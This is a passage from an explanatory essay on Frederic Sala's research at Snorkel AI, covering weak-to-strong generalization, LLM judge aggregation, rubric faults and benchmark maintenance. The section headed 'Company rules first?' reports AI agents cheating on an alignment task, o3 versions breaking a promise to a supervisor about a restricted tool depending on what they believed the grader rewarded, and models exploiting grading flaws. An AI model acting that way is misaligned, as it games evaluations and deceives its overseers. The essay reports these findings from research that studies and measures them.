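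Suppose the child labels photographs for an adult who has never heard of cars. Photographs that show only wheels get correct labels but teach the adult nothing about body shape. Photographs of cars without wheels show the body shape, but the child's labels for them are close to guesses. Only photographs with both features pair body shape, the hard pattern, with a reliable label. If 1,000 out of 10,000 photographs contain both, the adult has about 1,000 useful examples for learning body shape, and adding more photographs of wheels alone would not help.

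Shin and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's error on hard-only points, those with the hard pattern and not the easy one. In the simplest case, the student agrees with the teacher on all the overlap points that the teacher labeled correctly, and it treats similar points alike. Then

student's error ≤ d + ε − 2cε,

where ε is the teacher's error rate on hard-only points and d is how often the student disagrees with the teacher there. The number c measures how strongly the overlap points with correct labels connect, through similarity, to the hard-only points with wrong ones. With ε and d both at 0.4 and c at 0.8, the student's error is at most 16%, compared with the teacher's 40%. The share of overlap points does not appear in the formula, however. The claim that more of them helps rests on the counting argument above and on the experiments.

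#### Finding the overlap points

In real data nobody knows which points overlap, so Shin and colleagues estimate it in two steps. First, they sort the points by the weak model's confidence, find where the scores shift most clearly, and classify the points below that as hard-only. Then they compare each remaining point with the hard-only points, using a neural network's internal representation of the data. A point that closely resembles at least one hard-only point probably contains the hard pattern too, so they classify it as overlap, and they classify the rest as easy-only.

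The first step treats low confidence as a sign of a hard pattern, but a weak model may also be unsure because an example is ambiguous. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, concludes that the weak model must be well calibrated (its confidence must match how often it is right) and that the strong model must not train so long that it copies the weak model's errors.

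In the main experiments a model with 0.5 billion parameters, Qwen1.5, taught Llama 3, with 8 billion, on 19 datasets. The estimated overlap varied widely. These are average counts for three datasets of 5,000 points each:

| Dataset | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 744 | 407 | 3,850 |
| Anthropic's preference data | 296 | 2,729 | 1,976 |
| Paraphrase detection | 1,808 | 2,529 | 663 |

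For each dataset, Shin and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the proportion of overlap points from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with the proportion. It approached the ceiling on some datasets but stayed near or fell below the teacher's level on others. The researchers attribute the poor results to too few overlap points or to errors in detecting them. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with real data, because detection errors can explain any failure.

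Their experiments on artificial data are more convincing because they knew which points overlapped. Adding overlap points improved the student mainly on hard-only points, as predicted, while adding easy-only or hard-only points did not. Performance dropped sharply once 30% or more of the points detected as overlap were actually easy-only.

Shin and colleagues then used overlap to decide where to get data. Their algorithm samples every available source, estimates the overlap in each, and draws increasingly on the source with the most overlap while still checking the others. In a test with two sources, one with 90% overlap and the other with 10%, it beat random sampling on some datasets, including the Amazon reviews. But they had built the two sources with the same detection method that the algorithm uses, so the test did not check that method independently. They also warn that such gains will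 not always appear.

A later study of a similar problem shows that selecting data can help a great deal, but that good results may transfer poorly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to learn from a weak teacher on a set of chat preferences. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. One agent's method, "Overlap Density", recovered 75% while training on only half of the examples. It selected them using different signals from Shin's, such as whether similar examples had the same weak label, so it supports careful selection but does not replicate the 2024 result. The agents' best method recovered 97%. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small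 to distinguish from noise.

### Has Snorkel worked on this since 2015?

In the May 2024 post, Sala and his coauthors write that the Snorkel team has worked on weak-to-strong generalization "since 2015". Their footnote cites the 2016 paper on data programming and later research on weak supervision.

Weak-to-strong learning is related to the work of Ratner and colleagues, who also trained a model on unreliable labels. Burns and colleagues call it "a special type of weakly supervised learning". Shin, Cooper and Sala ran their experiment on nine weak supervision datasets, with Snorkel's label model as the teacher and a small neural network as the student. On many of them, the student began to outperform the label model as the share of overlap points rose. Overlap may therefore help explain why an end model can outperform the label model that trained it.

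But the 2016 method solves a different problem. It depends on comparing several sources, whereas Burns's student has a single teacher. The main 2016 theorem assumes that each labeling function is right 80% to 90% of the time when it votes, however hard the example is, but a weak teacher's errors cluster on the hard examples, where the student needs help. The 2016 end model also lacked the kind of knowledge that a large pretrained model has, which is central to Burns's explanation. And the people who wrote the labeling functions could recognize a correct answer. It is fair to say that Snorkel's founders had worked on a parent field since about 2015, but not on the problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisors.

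### Company rules first?

In 2024 it was reasonable for a company selling to banks and insurers to put those clients' rules first. Chatbots were already giving customers wrong answers, and no one had a superhuman model to align. But the comparison with flying saucers implied that aligning superhuman models was a remote problem, and by 2026 parts of that problem had appeared in existing models.

The agents in Wen's study, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, far outperformed the human researchers' baseline on their task, but they also tried to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify such entries because the task had answers they could check.

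A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it is harder to catch. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in July 2026 with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task no matter what and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the roles. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without it. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether the model kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

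This matters for a figure like 99% compliance because a model that follows the policy and a model that does whatever it predicts the test will reward can get the same score, then behave differently when nothing suggests they are being checked. Højmark and colleagues studied reinforcement learning and did not test Snorkel's chatbots, whereas Snorkel describes training with preference pairs. Still, a company usually starts from a model that another developer has already trained, and it may inherit this tendency along with the model's abilities.

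More data showing the desired behavior may not remove the problem. In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), training on synthetic documents seemed to give a model a desired belief, and the model passed behavioral tests. But it still became more broadly misaligned after it learned to exploit flaws in its grading during later training. Changing the prompts during that later training helped.

Sala and his coauthors have a reasonable reply, because they describe enterprise alignment as a step toward superalignment, not a reason to ignore it. A written company policy is a good place to start, since experts can check whether the model followed it. If developers cannot make a model obey a clear rule, they are unlikely to succeed with vaguer human values. Sala also worked on the harder problem that year, with Shin and Cooper.

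The reply is weak on one point, because the method from the May post works only when someone can say which requests are acceptable. Better templates do not help when nobody can judge the answer. Overlap density is more promising because it concerns what a model can learn beyond its teacher's knowledge, but the three company cases did not use it. The cases could also have tested more than obedience to the rule. For instance, Snorkel could train one copy of its financial chatbot to believe that graders reward compliance and another to believe that they reward sales, then compare how often each breaks the policy.

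## Evaluation and the idea of frontier data (2025–2026)

Snorkel's 99% compliance figure was hard to interpret because the company published so little about the test behind it. A benchmark, the set of tasks and scoring rules that developers use to compare models, is also a dataset, and mistakes in it can do more damage than mistakes in training data. A model trained on 10,000 examples can tolerate some wrong labels, which weak supervision relies on, but one broken task in a test of 89 can take more than a percentage point off every model's score. Developers use the scores to choose models and sometimes train models on the same tasks, so a model can also learn faulty behavior from a faulty test.

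Sala's research has moved toward evaluation. Six of the nine most recent papers that Snorkel AI lists on his page introduce benchmarks. One of them, SlopCodeBench, makes coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs to test whether their code becomes harder to build on, which a single attempt at a fixed problem does not show.

### The insurance underwriting benchmark

In Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (July 2025), Sala and Chris Glaze, a research scientist at the company, described a test of specialized office work. Snorkel invented an insurer, All National Insurance, and thousands of businesses that might apply to it for cover. Experienced underwriters, who decide whom to insure and on what terms, helped write the insurer's rules, the business profiles and the appropriate answers. They also checked the details for realism, including whether a given business would ever apply for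 small-business insurance.

In each conversation, a junior underwriter knows a few facts about an applicant and asks an AI assistant for help. The assistant can question the underwriter, search databases and read the insurer's guidelines. Snorkel AI says the average task takes three to seven steps of reasoning and tool use. For example, to decide whether an applicant counts as a small business, the assistant has to find the applicant's 2022 industry code and convert it to the 2012 version using two other tables. A government table then shows whether the limit for that industry is based on revenue or number of employees, and what the limit is. The assistant may still have to ask the underwriter for the applicant's revenue or number of employees.

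Overall accuracy ranged from single digits for the worst models to about 80% for the best. The averages across models were:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Setting deductibles | 78.4% |
| Classifying the business | 77.2% |
| Setting policy limits | 76.2% |
| Checking whether the insurer wants this kind of business | 61.5% |
| Recommending other products | 37.7% |

Glaze and Sala left out conversations that ended in basic software errors, so these averages somewhat overstate performance. Deductibles and limits were easy partly because the guidelines gave default values that often applied.

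In the most telling failure, OpenAI's best models recommended insurance products outside the guidelines 15% to 45% of the time, depending on the model. The advice sounded plausible because other insurers commonly sell such products. The models' general knowledge of insurance interfered with applying one insurer's rules, which supports Sala's view that companies need their own data.

The other failure, making mistakes with tools, is weaker evidence. In 36% of conversations, the assistant made at least one such mistake, such as querying a table without first checking its columns. Glaze and Sala found that better instructions helped. They left those instructions out because a real system has too many tools for instructions to cover every case, but a company could still tell its assistant to check the columns. They also didn't test whether training on expert data, which Snorkel sells, would fix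 either problem.

*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) later extended the test to 13 models and found that success fell by up to 20% when a model had to succeed on repeated attempts. By October 2026 Snorkel had a second version of the test, and the best model solved only about 30% of its tasks.

### How long a carefully checked benchmark lasts

On November 5, 2025, Sala and his colleague Kobie Crawford interviewed Mike Merrill of Stanford and Alex Shaw of the Laude Institute, which funds and builds research software. Merrill and Shaw helped create Terminal-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In the transcript, Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, Sala mostly asks questions, and the views on benchmark design are his guests'. His own remarks are mainly about managing contributors. He said many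 people offer to help Snorkel build data, but a handful end up doing most of the work.

Merrill acknowledged problems with the first version. One task required a video from YouTube, whose defenses against bots kept changing, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Other tasks had arbitrary pass marks or were too easy. For version 2.0, he and Shaw checked every task by hand and ran many agents on it. They wanted 100 tasks but kept only the 89 that met their standard. Merrill was highly confident that every remaining task was possible and gave consistent results. The hosts were not neutral, because Snorkel had contributed tasks.

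Six months later, version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, some tasks relied on outside software or services that had changed, some allowed too little time or computing power, and some had instructions that did not match their tests. Hand-checking should catch a mismatch between instructions and tests, though even a careful reviewer could not have foreseen every outside change.

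The models caught up quickly too. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #1* (2026), Shaw recalled that the better models scored 40% to 45% when version 2.0 came out, and about four months later the best results were between 75% and 80%. The later history, from leaderboards kept by the Terminal-Bench team, Snorkel and an independent tester, was:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Best score around release | Best later score |
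|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 40–45% | about 80% |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83% | 88% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34% | 43% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 54% | 65% |

The independent tester, in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), recorded the 88% in October and no longer runs that version on new models.

To repair version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours for each task in version 4.0. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored about 34% on version 3.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists them at 44.5% and 37.3% on the new version. Some of that gap may come from different settings or from chance, since each of the newer scores has a margin of error of nearly four points. But a buyer who compared the two models on version 3.0 would have seen no reason to prefer either.

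The team now maintains the benchmark like software. Developers must rerun their agents when the first part of the version number changes, but they only need to regrade saved results when the second part changes.

### Weaver: choosing an answer with imperfect judges

Terminal-Bench can check an agent's work with a program. Programs often can't check an essay or a medical explanation, so developers use LLM judges, which are language models that score another model's output. Like labeling functions, LLM judges make errors, and nobody knows in advance how accurate each one is.

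*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) applied weak supervision to this problem. Sala is ninth of its twelve authors. A language model that answers a question many times often gets it right at least once, but the right answer then has to be picked out. The paper's system, Weaver, does this using scores from LLM judges and from reward models, which are trained to score responses. It converts the scores to yes-or-no votes and discards the least useful sources. It then estimates the accuracy of the others from how often they agree, and picks the answer most likely to be correct. Weaver uses a labeled sample of about 1% of the questions to estimate the overall share of correct answers.

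The judges' individual success rates at picking a correct answer varied by up to 37.5 percentage points, which is why a plain average works badly. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and math tasks, compared with 86.7% for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically for reasoning.

Weaver therefore achieved with better selection what OpenAI had achieved with more training, but it takes a lot of computation to run because every question needs many answers and many judges. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computation for judging by up to 99.97%, though generating the answers still took as much computation as before.

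### What goes wrong when judges share mistakes

Weaver assumes that judges err independently. LLM judges often do not, because they were trained on similar data and may share biases, such as favoring long answers.

In the earlier example, three independent sources were right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and the average products of their votes were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Now suppose that the second and third sources both favor long answers. They agree more often, and their average product rises from 0.08 to 0.20, although no source has become more or less accurate. The three-source formula then gives

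a₁ = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.20) ≈ 0.38

a₂ = √(0.24 × 0.20 / 0.12) ≈ 0.63

which translates to accuracies of about 69% for the first source and 82% for the second. The formula has mistaken a shared taste for accuracy and now ranks the best source below the second.

The final verdicts are also less accurate. The second source gets a weight of 1.49, while the first and third get 0.80 and 0.65, or 1.45 together, so the second source decides every disagreement. The combined verdict is right only 70% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple majority vote. More data would not help, because the estimates would settle on the same wrong values.

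More judges can help. With two extra judges whose errors are independent, the first judge belongs to six groups of three. Five of those groups give its true accuracy of 80%, and only the group that includes both the second and third judges gives 69%, which shows that those two share mistakes.

### CARE: separating quality from shared tastes

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), with Sala as last author, presents a method based on this kind of information. The method assumes that each judge's score depends on the hidden quality of the answer and on hidden confounders, influences such as length that affect several judges' scores but are not part of quality.

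CARE first calculates how each pair of judges is related after accounting for all the others. It splits the resulting table, Θ, into two parts:

Θ = S − L.

S contains direct links between particular judges, and most of its entries are zero. L contains the effects of a few hidden influences on many judges. CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, treats the strongest pattern in L as quality and the others as confounders, then weights the judges accordingly.

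CARE-Tensor, the version for yes-or-no and preference judgments, uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then extends the three-source idea by analyzing the three groups' scores together. If the confounder is length, this recovers the typical scores for good long answers, good short ones, bad long ones and bad short ones. It uses these typical scores to calculate the probability that a new answer is good.

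Both versions need some way to tell quality from a confounder. By default, CARE assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length influenced most judges more than correctness did, CARE could treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

They tested CARE with 11 to 20 fairly small language models as judges on 12 public datasets. On the six with yes-or-no or preference judgments, the accuracies were:

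| Dataset | Majority vote | Weak supervision assuming independence | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.9% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 57.5% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 57.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.9% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

On the two PKU datasets, the method that assumed independence did more than 12 points worse than a majority vote, as expected from the worked example if the judges shared mistakes. CARE-Tensor beat every competing method on five of the six datasets, but the choice of version matters, since CARE-SVD scored only 54.3% on SHP.

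CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority voting on one dataset. Relative to the best competing method on that dataset, the reduction was about 8%. CARE was also less likely to accept answers with no content. Majority voting accepted answers consisting only of the words "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. For answers consisting only of "Solution", CARE-Tensor reduced the rate only from 56% to 37%.

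### RIFT: eight ways a rubric fails

Better aggregation cannot fix a test whose judges apply the wrong criteria. Many benchmarks give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output. Sala told students in his April 2026 lecture slides for *CS 639*, a course on foundation models, that building a rubric is "not trivial" (Sala, 2026).

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, catalogued what goes wrong. All seven authors, including Sala, work at Snorkel. Three experts criticized 85 rubrics from five public sources, two written by people and three generated automatically, and revised their list of faults until new rubrics stopped revealing new ones. They ended with eight:

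| Fault | What is wrong | Written by people | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without saying what counts | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one criterion | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a fact check without supplying the facts | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing or adds needless demands | 63% | 20% |
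| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the task asked for | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | Counts the same thing twice | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers similar scores | 21% | 40% |
| Hackable | Lets a poor answer score highly through padding or similar tricks | 0% | 13% |

People who wrote rubrics tended to add requirements that were not in the task, while automatic methods produced vaguer criteria. Qi and colleagues recommend generating a broad draft rubric and having experts correct it, which is close to what Snorkel sells. The samples seem to be small, since all the reported percentages are consistent with 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. With so few, the difference in the share of hackable rubrics, 0% versus 13%, could easily be due to chance.

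The experts agreed 87% of the time on whether a rubric had a given fault. Automatic detection varied much more from fault to fault. The best F1 score, 0.925 on a scale from 0 to 1, was for subjective rubrics, but that fault is so common that flagging every rubric would have scored about 0.84. Both language models that Qi and colleagues tried scored zero on hackable rubrics. This gap is serious because a model in training can learn to exploit such a rubric.

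The rubrics' faults also explain little of the disagreement between judges and people. In the two sources with human preferences, rubrics averaged 3.66 faults when the judge disagreed with people and 3.15 when it agreed. The correlation was 0.16, so most of the disagreement must have other causes, such as the judge itself.

### Frontier data

Sala proposed a broader idea of useful data, which he called frontier data, in a seminar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He defined it as data "near the capability boundary", with information that weaker processes can partly use and stronger models can use more fully. The only evidence of what he argued is the abstract, UMass CICS's *Data at the AI Frontier*. No recording, transcript or date for the seminar has been found.

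His first two examples are his work on weak-to-strong generalization and the use of programs for labeling, as in Alchemist. He then turns to "hybrid" foundation models and argues that more varied data may need more varied model designs. He calls for designing data, supervision and architecture together.

The idea of frontier data differs from the older slogan that data matters more than models, which treats the two as rivals. Frontier data can only be defined relative to particular models, because the same example may be too hard for one model, useful to another and trivial for a third. It also goes out of date. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was near the frontier in November 2025, but within a year the best models could complete most of its tasks. Sala also calls for new architectures, which brings back the model-centric work that the slogan played down.

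The definition is still too loose to determine whether a particular dataset qualifies. To apply it, a researcher would have to choose a weaker and a stronger model, give both the same tasks several times, and decide in advance which success rates count. Frontier tasks might be those that the weaker model solves 10% to 50% of the time and the stronger one 50% to 90%.

Sala claims that frontier data is useful, but success rates only measure its difficulty. The researcher would also need to train the stronger model on, say, 10,000 frontier examples, and compare the result with training on 10,000 random examples and on 10,000 that are simply hard. If the model trained on frontier examples did no better on a separate test, the term "frontier" would add nothing to "difficult". Repeating the experiment with later models would show how quickly such data becomes less useful.

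The Terminal-Bench team counts a task as saturated, and so too easy, once all the latest models solve it in five attempts out of five. The upper limit of difficulty is harder to define, because a task that no model solves may be too hard for them or may be broken, and it usually takes an expert to find out which.
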